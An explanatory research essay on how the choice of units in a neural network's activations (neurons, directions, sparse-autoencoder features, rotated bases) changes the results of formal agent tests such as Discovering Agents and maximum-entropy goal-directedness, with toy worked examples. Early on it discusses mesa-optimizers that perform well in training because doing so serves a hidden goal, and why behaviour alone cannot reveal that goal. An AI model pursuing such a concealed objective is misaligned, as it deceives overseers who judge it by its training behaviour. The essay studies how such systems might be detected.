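# How the choice of units affects tests for agents inside neural networks

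## Inner optimizers, causal models and the units of a network

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose constants, called weights, are learned in training. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs score well on some measure, but it doesn't specify how the network should arrive at those outputs. The network may run something like a decision process, in which it represents several options, scores them against a goal and outputs the best. Researchers can look for such a process with formal procedures called agent tests, in which they intervene on a set of variables and check whether, or how far, some of them behave like an agent's decisions.

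In a board game or a market the variables are fairly obvious: a move, a price. A network has thousands or millions of internal numbers, its activations, and researchers can group and recombine them in endlessly many ways. Whatever a researcher treats as one variable of the network is a unit. A test may report an agent, or miss one, because of the units and not because of anything the network computes, and such a result is a basis artefact. (A basis, strictly, is a set of coordinate axes for a layer's activations, but the literature often uses the word for any choice of units.)

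### Optimizers inside trained models

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied most of the vocabulary for this possibility. It calls a system an optimizer if the system searches internally through a space of candidates, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective function it represents explicitly. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through settings of the weights. If the trained network also runs a search, towards an objective of its own that, unlike the training objective, no programmer wrote down, it is a mesa-optimizer.

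The term "inner optimizer" applies to the whole network, insofar as the algorithm it runs is a search, and not to a small agent somewhere inside it. The definition doesn't imply that the search is confined to a few distinct units.

Training might produce a mesa-optimizer because search copes well with varied environments, working out a fresh answer for each case. Search can also be compact, since a general maze-solving routine is shorter than turn-by-turn directions through one long maze. But training proceeds by small steps and may never reach a search algorithm if a partial one is useless, and any pressure towards fast computation favours ready-made rules of thumb. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

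Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because only its designer ran a search. Any behaviour fits some objective, even if only "do what this system does", so a good fit is little evidence that a system is an optimizer. Behaviour also does not settle which objective a real optimizer has. Suppose training rewards a network for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" then produce identical behaviour throughout training, and the behaviour differs only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. Someone who could read the objective from the network's internals would not need to test it in such a maze. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a mesa-optimizer that performs well in training because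 doing so serves some other goal, which makes good behaviour in training very weak evidence that the network has the intended objective.

They concede that there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer, which makes it hard to judge whether a given model is one, even by looking inside it. The definition they do offer depends heavily on the phrase "represents explicitly". That phrase is also the part most sensitive to the choice of units, because a quantity can occupy a single coordinate in one description of a layer and be spread over every coordinate in another.

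### A network as a causal model

Agent tests operate on structural causal models. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition. The model has exogenous variables U, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables V, whose values the model computes. Each endogenous variable has a function, vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ), that gives its value from those of its parents, paᵢ. The values of U therefore determine the values of V. The model also includes a probability distribution over U.

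An intervention, written do(Z = z′), replaces the function for Z with the constant z′. Z then no longer depends on its parents, but variables downstream of Z still depend on it.

A toy network makes this concrete. It has two inputs: x, the estimated worth of going left, and y, the estimated worth of going right. Its single hidden layer holds two numbers:

a₁ = x + y and a₂ = y − x

The output is "right" if a₂ is above zero and "left" otherwise. The variables x and y are exogenous, while a₁, a₂ and the output are endogenous. With x = 3 and y = 5, the layer has a₁ = 8 and a₂ = 2, so the output is "right". The intervention do(a₂ = −1) makes the output "left" whatever the inputs, while do(a₁ = 100) does not change it.

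A large network can also be treated as a causal model. The input data are the exogenous variables, the activations and outputs are the endogenous variables, and the causal graph shows which values feed into which. A researcher can overwrite any activation and rerun the network from that point. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that unobservable variables, the usual obstacle to causal inference, are therefore not a problem.

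Intervening on a unit can make it seem to have almost no effect, even if it matters a good deal in normal operation, because other units may compensate. When McGrath and colleagues overwrote the output of one attention layer (a layer that moves information between positions in the text) in a language model with 7 billion parameters, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution and partly compensated for the change.

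The variables in that experiment were the outputs of whole layers, each a long vector of numbers. That was a reasonable choice, but not the only possible one.

### Four kinds of unit in one small layer

The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) lists the causal units researchers have used: full layers, neurons or sets of neurons, and directions that do not line up with neurons. The main trade-off it describes is between how fine the units are and how many there are. A whole layer is too coarse to separate a goal from a plan if both pass through it. The main finer options are neurons, directions, sparse-autoencoder features and high-level variables.

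A neuron is a single coordinate of a layer, such as a₁ or a₂ in the toy network. The network already computes each neuron separately, so no extra method is needed to find them. But neurons often make poor variables. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes the problem as polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several unrelated things. The toy layer has a mild version of this problem, since a₁ mixes the worth of going left with the worth of going right.

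A direction is a weighted sum of coordinates. In the toy layer, (a₁ − a₂)/2 recovers x and (a₁ + a₂)/2 recovers y, although neither quantity has its own coordinate. Intervening on a direction means moving several coordinates together. Raising x from 3 to 6 while holding y at 5 shifts the layer from (8, 2) to (11, −1) and flips the output to "left". Moving a₁ alone from 8 to 11 does not change the output. Several directions together span a subspace, which can serve as one unit whose value is a vector. Using directions as units requires finding the right ones, and according to the survey, this search often requires an external component, such as a classifier or an autoencoder.

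A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Each entry, called an SAE feature, has a fixed direction in the layer and an activation value that depends on the input. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted many interpretable features this way from a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind current language models. SAE features are not strictly a basis, because they outnumber the layer's dimensions. An activation vector can therefore be written as a combination of features in infinitely many ways, rather than the single way a basis allows, and the SAE's training selects among them by favoring few active entries.

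High-level variables are functions of many activations, and they need not be weighted sums. In the toy network, the worth of the better option is (a₁ + |a₂|)/2, which is 5 when the layer holds (8, 2). No direction in the layer equals that quantity for all inputs. Such a variable usually comes from a hypothesis about the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that adds three numbers, perhaps by first computing x + y at some set of neurons and then adding z. To test this hypothesis, they propose an interchange intervention, in which they run the network on (4, 5, 6), copy the activations at those neurons, and paste them into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and the outputs for all other pairs of inputs follow the same pattern. Showing that a classifier can read x + y from those neurons would be weaker evidence, because a classifier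 can read information that has no causal effect on the output.

### More features than dimensions

An SAE dictionary would be needlessly large if a layer could represent only as many separate things as it has coordinates. The reason to suspect otherwise is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated in very small networks. They speak of features of the input, roughly its meaningful properties, and suppose that each corresponds to a direction in the layer. Their network squeezes the features x into a narrower layer and tries to recover them:

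h = Wx, then y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. In one experiment, the network had five features of unequal importance and a layer with two dimensions.

The outcome depended on sparsity, or how often each feature was zero. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

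When five features are arranged as a regular pentagon in a plane, intervening on one also changes the linear read-outs of the other four. Neighbouring directions meet at 72 degrees and the others at 144 degrees, so raising one feature by 1 raises the read-out of each of its two neighbours by about 0.31 and lowers the read-outs of the remaining two by about 0.81. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a bias b of about −0.31 or lower removes the rest, so the network can tolerate the interference as long as few features are active at once. The five directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all five feature values leaves the layer's two activations unchanged, and a researcher who sees only the activations cannot detect the change.

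High-dimensional layers have far more room than a plane because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension n, even though only n directions can be mutually perpendicular. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which studies the same kind of toy model, states that directions can stay perpendicular as long as the network represents no more features than the layer has dimensions, and must overlap past that point. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what to generalize from toy models to real networks.

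### Which axes are special

Superposition explains why features might not line up with neurons. But there is reason to expect them to line up in the first place only if the layer has a privileged basis, which is a set of axes that the architecture or the training makes special.

Word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at a network's input, have no privileged basis in principle. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M and the weights that read the embeddings by M⁻¹, we get the same model in different coordinates. Elhage and colleagues typically reserve the word "neuron" for the axes of a privileged basis. By that usage, a₁ and a₂ in the toy network are arbitrary axes and not really neurons, because no nonlinearity acts on them one at a time.

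The same freedom exists at the centre of a transformer. Each block of a transformer reads a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. Write a block as F(x) = Bσ(Ax), where the matrix A reads from the stream, σ is a nonlinear function and B writes back to the stream. Let Q be a rotation, so that QᵀQ is the identity. Now rotate the stream, x′ = Qx, and counter-rotate the weights, A′ = AQᵀ and B′ = QB. The new block computes

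B′σ(A′x′) = QBσ(AQᵀQx) = QBσ(Ax) = QF(x)

The rotation cancels before the nonlinearity, and B′ reapplies it afterwards. Since x′ + QF(x) = Q(x + F(x)), the whole stream stays rotated by Q from block to block. The final read-out matrix is also counter-rotated, so it undoes the rotation and the outputs do not change.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that rotating the residual stream need not change the function a transformer computes if the transformer uses RMSNorm, which rescales the stream by its length, because rotation preserves length. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average across coordinates, which singles out one direction, but they show how to fold that operation into the neighbouring weights. They then rotated each block's signal onto its principal components and deleted the coordinates with the least variance. This removed up to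 25% of the parameters of the language model LLAMA-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on their tasks. The choice of rotation determined which coordinates could be deleted with little loss of performance.

*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms that a rotation changes the network's function if the weights are not adjusted to compensate. When they are adjusted, the paper finds that the original and rotated networks agree to about 14 decimal places.

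This freedom disappears inside a block, between A and B. There σ usually acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating a vector before σ and rotating it back afterwards generally gives a different result from applying σ alone. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. According to *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), the only invertible matrices that can be applied before ReLU and undone after it without changing the result are those that reorder the coordinates and rescale them by positive factors. The neuron axes are the only set of axes that all these matrices preserve. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes that smooth alternatives to ReLU that are common in language models, such as GELU and SiLU, do not allow even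 the rescaling. The architecture of these hidden layers therefore supplies a set of axes and favours features that align with them, though superposition can override this.

Training can make some axes of the residual stream look special for reasons that have little to do with what the network computes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated why a few residual coordinates in trained transformers take enormous values, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. In their own model, with 200 million parameters, a typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280. They ruled out normalization as the cause. When they rotated a whole model and adjusted its weights to compensate, its loss changed by less than it varies between random seeds, so the finished network did not need its particular axes. The most likely cause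 was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation, since models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam showed no privileged basis in the residual stream.

More recent evidence suggests that the choice of units is only loosely constrained. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained 12-layer transformers from different random seeds and found that two of them represented their concepts in nearly perpendicular frames, although their read-outs agreed. He also chose a basis at random and added a training term that prescribed it, and the models adopted it with no loss of quality. These results are what would be expected from the rotation argument, but they come from one author's preprint on models of about 125 million parameters,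 so they are little evidence about the largest systems.

Each direction in the original residual stream has an exact counterpart in the rotated stream, and intervening on that counterpart has the same effect on the output. The rotational symmetry therefore counts against using raw residual coordinates as units but leaves directions as candidates, without helping to choose among them.

Even in the toy network, that choice affects whether anything looks like an agent. When the layer is described by a₁ and a₂, the output depends only on whether one of them passes a threshold, which is nearly a pure reflex. When it is described by x and y, the layer holds a score for each of two options and the output is the option with the higher score, which is the smallest possible search. Both descriptions are correct, and they describe the same function. Agent tests take their variables as given, so a researcher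 has to decide beforehand which of the many coordinates that can express the function belong in the test.

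## How the formal agent tests depend on the variables they are given

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed what they call the first formal causal definition of agents. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The definition builds on the difference between acting for a reason and happening to have a useful effect. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would probably choose another price if it learned that its customers were less sensitive to price, but a rock that happens to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

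This suggests an experiment that changes how the actions influence the world and checks whether the policy changes too. But the experimenter needs a list of variables before starting. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) states in its summary that the algorithm works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions", a condition missing from the summary of the 2022 version.

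### A mouse on ice

The running example is a world of three squares in a row, with a mouse in the middle. The variable D is the mouse's choice to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse's final position X matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise the mouse slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The variable U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

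Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If the cheese is usually on the left instead (q = 0.1), the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change should go left. They also swap if the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way (p = 0.25).

Kenton and colleagues call D, X and U object-level variables. Each has a mechanism variable, which sets how it depends on its parents. The mechanism variables are the slip parameter p for X, the cheese parameter q for U, and the mouse's decision rule for D, written X̃, Ũ and D̃ respectively. Setting D makes the mouse go one way on one occasion without changing its decision rule, whereas setting X̃ or Ũ changes the world in a way that the mouse can find out about and adapt to.

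Kenton and colleagues illustrate the distinction by imagining that the mouse plays the game repeatedly and can learn only from earlier rounds. A mechanism intervention applies in every round, and the experimenter records the mouse's rule once its behaviour has settled. An object-level intervention applies in a single later round, so the mouse cannot adapt to it.

The test begins with leave-one-out discovery. For each ordered pair of variables, the experimenter holds all the others fixed, varies the first and checks whether the distribution of the second changes. If it changes under any setting of the remaining variables, the experimenter draws an arrow from the first to the second. The mouse example has six variables, which make 30 ordered pairs, and seven of these get an arrow. Two arrows join object-level variables (D → X and X → U), and each of the three mechanisms has an arrow to its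 own variable. The remaining two, X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃, are there because the mouse's rule responds to the ice and to the cheese.

The mouse adapts to both, but it wants only the cheese. To capture this, Kenton and colleagues define a terminal arrow. An arrow from W̃ to Ṽ is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- Ṽ still responds to W̃ after the experimenter has removed W's effects on its children.
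- Ṽ stops responding to W̃ once the experimenter has removed V's effects on its children.

The arrow Ũ → D̃ is terminal. U has no children, so it has no outgoing links to remove. If the mouse's choice no longer affected where it landed, the mouse would have no reason to change its rule when the location of the cheese changed. The arrow X̃ → D̃ is not terminal, because the mouse would stop adapting to the slipperiness of the ice if it were equally likely to get cheese wherever it landed.

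A second algorithm uses the arrows to label the variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Every other variable is a chance variable. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. In this example, the algorithm finds one agent, with decision D and utility U. The mouse's position X, which is valuable only as a means to U, is a chance variable.

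### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the correct diagram of decisions, utilities and agents, under five assumptions. Each agent's decisions must lead to its own utilities along directed paths, and these paths may not join one agent's decisions or utilities to another's. Agents must choose the best available rule under every mechanism intervention. When two rules are equally good, an agent must always break the tie the same way. Terminal arrows may point only to the mechanisms of real decisions. Finally, the experimenter must be able to make any variable any deterministic function of its parents.

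The last assumption is less of a problem in a neural network than in a laboratory, because a researcher can overwrite a unit with any function of the units before it. The assumption that the agent chooses optimally is much less realistic, since training only approximates the best policy. Under weaker conditions, the algorithms still find a true decision, but they may also mislabel other variables as decisions. The variable set must then include the utility or something on the path to it, and the agent must be able to respond to the interventions.

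Two of their examples show what happens when the assumption about separate agents fails. If a human and a robot share one utility, the algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. If an agent can affect its own utility only through another agent's reaction, the algorithm labels its decision and utility as chance variables.

The number of experiments the procedure requires also grows quickly with the number of variables. To show that an arrow is absent, the experimenter has to try every setting of all the other variables. A layer with 1,000 two-valued units has 999,000 ordered pairs, and each pair has 2⁹⁹⁸ settings of the remaining units, before counting any mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient discovery methods exist, but these usually require further assumptions. Anyone who applied the test to a large network would first have to group its activations into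 a small number of units, and the choice of grouping could determine the result.

### When the true decision or utility is missing

Kenton and colleagues note that omitting a variable from the model can change which of the remaining variables the algorithm labels as decisions or utilities. If the model omits a utility but includes its parents, the algorithm labels the parents as utilities. If the model omits a decision but includes its children, the algorithm labels the children as decisions.

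Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds the thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are correct or incorrect. When the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. If the blueprint is left out, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. If correctness is left out instead, the blueprint is again the decision, but the thermometer becomes the utility. Kenton and colleagues do not consider these results contradictory. Without the blueprint, the thermometer's mechanism is the distribution of thermometers that get built, which does respond to the goal, rather than the relation between blueprint and product.

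The same thing happens to the mouse. Without U in the model, a change in the ice still changes the mouse's rule and X has no children left, so the test labels X as the utility. The mouse then appears to want to be on the right-hand square for its own sake. Without D, the distribution of X responds to the cheese (the mouse ends up on the right with probability 0.75 when q = 0.9 and 0.25 when q = 0.1), so the test labels the mouse's position as a decision. In both cases the test finds an agent but misidentifies what it does or wants. If the model contains only D, there is no other mechanism for D̃ to respond to, and the test finds no agent.

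Kenton and colleagues accept that the labels hold only relative to a choice of variables, which they call a frame. They advise modellers to choose variables that can be clearly measured and set, and to make sure that no value of one variable logically rules out a value of another. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) extends the point about frames to agency in general.

Grouping variables can also change the number of agents. One example is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards). A critic estimates the reward that each action will bring, and an actor uses these estimates to pick an action. The detailed model contains two agents. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of that estimate, so neither agent's utility is the reward itself. A coarser model that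 leaves out the critic contains one agent, whose utility is the reward.

Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate but don't give an argument for the coarser one. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) argue that it is a valid abstraction of the detailed model. They also prove that non-trivial agency can't emerge at higher levels of abstraction. So if the detailed model contains no real adaptation, a legitimate coarse model can't create any, although it can merge several agents into one.

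These examples are fairly easy for the test because their variables already correspond to things like choices, positions and rewards. A harder case would be a simulated world recorded as a grid, where each variable is the colour of one location. The agents move around, so no single variable corresponds to an agent. The colour of almost any location could respond to almost any change in the agents' incentives, so the algorithm might well label nearly every variable a decision. To find the agents, a researcher would need variables that are functions of many locations, and a way to translate an intervention on such a variable into changes of colour. A researcher working with raw activations has much the same problem.

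### Why a frozen policy is usually not an agent

Under this definition, whether a thermostat is an agent depends on where we draw its boundary. Suppose someone modifies a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat keeps switching it as before, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. If its designers had known about the modification, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. The system that includes the training process is an agent, but the learned policy generally is not, because a frozen policy does not adapt when the effects of its actions change.

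This is a problem for finding agents inside a trained network. A unit's mechanism is the function that computes it from earlier units, and that function is fixed by the trained weights, which don't change when the environment does. Leave-one-out discovery would therefore find no arrow into any unit's mechanism, and so no decisions, whether the units were neurons, directions or SAE features. The choice of units couldn't produce a false agent, because the test would never find an agent at all, even in a network that runs an elaborate search.

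Every variable counts as an agent if we allow a constant utility, since any behaviour is then optimal. To exclude such cases, Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour, given the same parents, differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. A unit with frozen weights does not meet this condition.

A researcher could include the training process among the variables and retrain the network every time an experiment changes the environment. The test would then reveal little about what the trained network does internally. A mesa-optimizer would turn out differently if it were trained with the cheese elsewhere, but so would a network that had memorized a table of reflexes. Even the bottle cap, Hubinger and colleagues' example of a non-optimizer, would pass the test if its designer were included. Retraining also makes it hard to match units between networks,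 since a new random seed was enough to change the frame in Oskin's transformers.

A network with frozen weights can still behave flexibly, however. Suppose someone trains three policies only with the cheese on the left. One has learned always to go left and still does so when the cheese moves. Another takes the grid as input and has learned to go wherever the cheese is, so it follows the cheese to the right without retraining. The third is a language model in a simulated world, which observes that objects now fall more slowly, reasons about this in text and adjusts its movements. It seems odd to say that the last two do not adapt. One can reply to Kenton and colleagues that the relevant mechanism is the process by which the network works out a policy from its context (the text or observations it has received so far), rather than the training process. On this reading, a network with frozen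 weights can be an agent.

This reply is compatible with an example in Kenton and colleagues' own appendix, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms and receives a reward. Its policy in the second round depends on the arm and the reward in the first. Kenton and colleagues remove the first round's arm and reward from the model, which leaves a direct arrow from the first round's reward mechanism to the second round's policy. They then merge the corresponding mechanisms of the two rounds, and the test correctly identifies the choice of arm as a decision and the reward as a utility. This derivation doesn't require the policy to change through new weights. If both rounds fit into a language model's context, the activations can carry the information from the first round to the second.

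But the reply makes the choice of variables more important, because a researcher would have to decide which activations hold the policy the network has inferred and which hold the action it takes. Even the simple policy that follows the cheese has two defensible descriptions. It counts as an agent if it is described as adapting its rule ("go left" or "go right") to the cheese's location, but not if it is described as applying one unchanging rule ("go to the cheese") to a varying observation.

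### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that applies directly to a frozen policy. The test, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), gives a score rather than a yes-or-no verdict. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system insofar as doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

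To calculate the score, we pick a variable D that might be a decision and a utility function 𝒰 that it might pursue. An agent could pursue 𝒰 with any degree of skill. So for each level of expected utility that some policy can reach, we take the most random policy that reaches it, which assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its skill. These are the maximum entropy policies. The score measures how well the best of them predicts the actual behaviour, compared with a uniformly random guess:

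MEG_𝒰(π) = max E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

Here π is the actual policy, and the maximum is taken over the maximum entropy policies π*. Pa_D stands for D's parents, and |dom(D)| is the number of values D can take. If there are several decisions, the sum covers all of them. Logarithms are natural.

Suppose that a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right, each with probability ½, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 otherwise. With a single decision, a maximum entropy policy chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × utility), where β measures how reliably it picks the better option. At β = log 2 the two options have weights 2 and ½, which gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and matches the mouse. The average log-probability of the mouse's actual choices is then

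0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50

A coin flip would score log ½ = −0.69, so MEG is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have an MEG of log 2 = 0.69, and so would one that always went away from it, because β can be negative and consistent avoidance is just as predictable.

MacDermott and colleagues prove two properties of the score that matter for the choice of units. A variable that cannot affect the utility always scores zero, and a single decision with n possible values scores at most log n. The maximum score therefore depends on how finely the modeller divides the variable.

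The score is best understood as a measure of the evidence that a policy is aiming for a goal. MacDermott and colleagues calculated it for optimal policies in a small grid world with a cliff. The score was 37.8 when the goal was one square long and 21.4 when it was two squares long, because the longer goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of aiming for it. When they searched for the best-fitting utility function instead of using the real one, the scores averaged 34.3 and 32.1. The policy for the longer goal headed for the nearest goal square, so a narrower goal also fitted its behaviour well.

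MacDermott and colleagues list the choice of variables among the limitations of MEG. If a researcher allows any utility function over a system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some function rewards exactly what the system does. They therefore say that scoring a language model on its text output would not be very insightful. If the researcher doesn't measure the variable the system pursues, the score can be misleadingly low. Replacing a two-valued variable with a finer one can also change the score.

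One of their theorems covers cases where some intermediate variables screen a decision off from a target, meaning that once we know those variables' values, the decision gives no further information about the target. The decision then scores at least as high for goal-directedness towards the intermediate variables as towards the target, if we allow any utility function over each. In a plain feedforward network, the whole next layer screens a unit off from the output. Any unit that looks goal-directed towards the output therefore looks at least as goal-directed towards the next layer, which is awkward because that layer is just the next step of arithmetic.

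The rock in the pipe is also a problem for MEG, since MEG depends only on what a system does and not on what it would do in a different world. Suppose a model allows ten sizes of rock, only one of which blocks the pipe. The rock that happens to have this size is the unique best choice, so it scores log 10 = 2.30, far more than the mouse that always finds the cheese. Kenton and colleagues had raised this kind of objection to an earlier definition, which measured how well a goal compresses a description of behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the related weakness that MEG may not generalize beyond the situations in which it is measured, and suggest that calculating it under interventions might help.

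*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises the more basic objection that it can be unclear which goal a system has. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or simply to stop being hungry, and each goal gives a different utility function. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that classifiers trained on a model's internal activations have the same difficulty separating a goal from a slightly more detailed version of it. They conclude that a score like MEG's indicates only how well a formal model fits a system, and that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. This conclusion seems stronger than their argument supports, because different utility functions often make different predictions, and MEG can compare them. But if two goals lead to the same behaviour in every situation tested, the score can't separate them.

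MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply MEG inside networks by letting the candidate utility functions take hidden activations as input, which would use activations to describe what the system pursues. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combined behavioural tests with classifiers that decode a model's representation of its surroundings and its plans from its activations in a navigation task. Someone looking for an agent inside a network might also treat the hidden units themselves as decisions, as the worked example at the end of this section does.

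### What makes a variable a mechanism

MEG does not need mechanism variables, which MacDermott and colleagues regard as an advantage. They argue that we can write the same causal model with or without these variables, and that *Discovering Agents* gives different answers depending on which version we use.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees the cheese. If the cheese's side is an ordinary object-level variable and the model has no mechanism variables, Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds no agent. But the cheese's side also determines which movement succeeds, so a modeller could equally treat it as a mechanism. The mouse's response to it then counts as adaptation, and the algorithm finds an agent. MEG gives the same score in both versions. MacDermott and colleagues say the problem is that Kenton and colleagues do not define what makes a variable a mechanism.

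Repeated rounds provide a partial answer. The cheese's side is an ordinary variable if the cheese moves every round, and a mechanism if the cheese stays put long enough for the mouse to learn where it is. This rule works for a laboratory mouse but is harder to apply to a network that can pick up a regularity from a few lines of context, because the same fact might be a passing observation at one point in the text and a stable feature of the world a little later.

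Mechanism variables can also carry information that an ordinary diagram omits. One example is a recommender system that is rewarded for the clicks a model of the user predicts, rather than the clicks it gets. An earlier analysis judged this design safe because its diagram had no path to the reward through the user's changed opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that developers usually fit such a model to past clicks, so a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predicted clicks and therefore the system's policy. A design that derived its predictions in some other way could have the same object-level diagram without this influence. Dropping mechanism variables would hide this difference, so the ambiguity is a reason to specify them carefully, and not necessarily to drop them.

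### One layer in two bases

No published study appears to have run either test on the same network's activations in several bases. A small constructed example can illustrate how the scores might change, but it is not an experimental result.

The cheese's side S and a bit of context C are independent, and each is −1 or +1 with probability ½. A hidden layer has two units, D = S and N = C. The outcome is a success if D has the same sign as S and a failure otherwise, including when D is zero. The utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

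On each input, exactly one of D's two possible values succeeds. D always takes that value, so it scores log 2 ≈ 0.69. N has no effect on the outcome and scores zero. In these units, the layer contains one goal-directed variable and one irrelevant variable.

If we rotate the layer by 45 degrees, its coordinates become a = (D + N)/√2 and b = (D − N)/√2. We can then adjust the read-out to recover D as (a + b)/√2, which leaves the outcome the same on every input.

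| S | C | D | N | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | √2 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | √2 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −√2 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −√2 | 0 |

Each new unit can be −√2, 0 or √2. To score a, we treat it as the decision, let it depend on S and C, and leave b as the network computes it. When S = C = +1, b is 0, and only a = √2 succeeds. When S = +1 and C = −1, b is √2, so a = 0 and a = √2 both succeed. The cases with S = −1 are the same with all signs reversed.

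The best-fitting maximum entropy policy always picks a successful value, and picks evenly if there are two. It therefore predicts a with certainty on half the inputs and with probability ½ on the other half. The average log-probability is −½ log 2, while a uniform guess among three values scores −log 3. So

MEG(a) = log 3 − ½ log 2 = 1.10 − 0.35 = 0.75

The calculation for b is the same with the two kinds of input swapped, so b also scores 0.75. The rotated layer appears to contain two goal-directed units, each scoring higher than D did, although the network computes the same function as before.

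The increase from 0.69 to 0.75 means little because it depends on how many values we allow each unit to take. If D could also be zero, it would score log 3 = 1.10. If we let every unit take very many evenly spaced values between its observed extremes, D would score about 0.69 and a and b about 0.35 each, so the rotated units would look less goal-directed than D. Two units would still appear goal-directed instead of one, because the outcome depends on both coordinates in the rotated basis but only one in the original.

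Treating the whole layer as a single vector-valued unit removes the discrepancy if we restrict it to the four states the network reaches. Two of the four succeed on every input, so the score is log 4 − log 2 = 0.69 in both bases. If we allow all nine combinations of a and b, three succeed on each input and the score is log 9 − log 3 = 1.10. The network never produces five of these nine states, such as a = b = √2, which corresponds to D = 2 and N = 0. The score for the vector-valued unit is therefore independent of the basis only if the set of allowed states is too, and we can no longer tell from it where in the layer the goal-directed part lies.

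With frozen weights, the algorithm in *Discovering Agents* would find no agent in either basis. Now suppose a training process re-optimized each unit's rule whenever the experimenter changed which sign counts as a success. In the original basis, only D's rule would respond. In the rotated basis, the rules for a and b would both respond, and the algorithm would assign them to the same agent because they share a utility. It would then report one agent with two decisions, whereas MEG gives two separately goal-directed units.

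The advice that variables should never logically exclude one another favours the original basis if D and N are always −1 or +1. D and N can then occur in any combination, but a = √2 means that both are +1, so b must be zero. However, assuming that D and N are two-valued is nearly the same as having already chosen them as the units. If each coordinate can be any real number, as activations usually can, then every pair of values for a and b is possible and the advice does not favour either basis.

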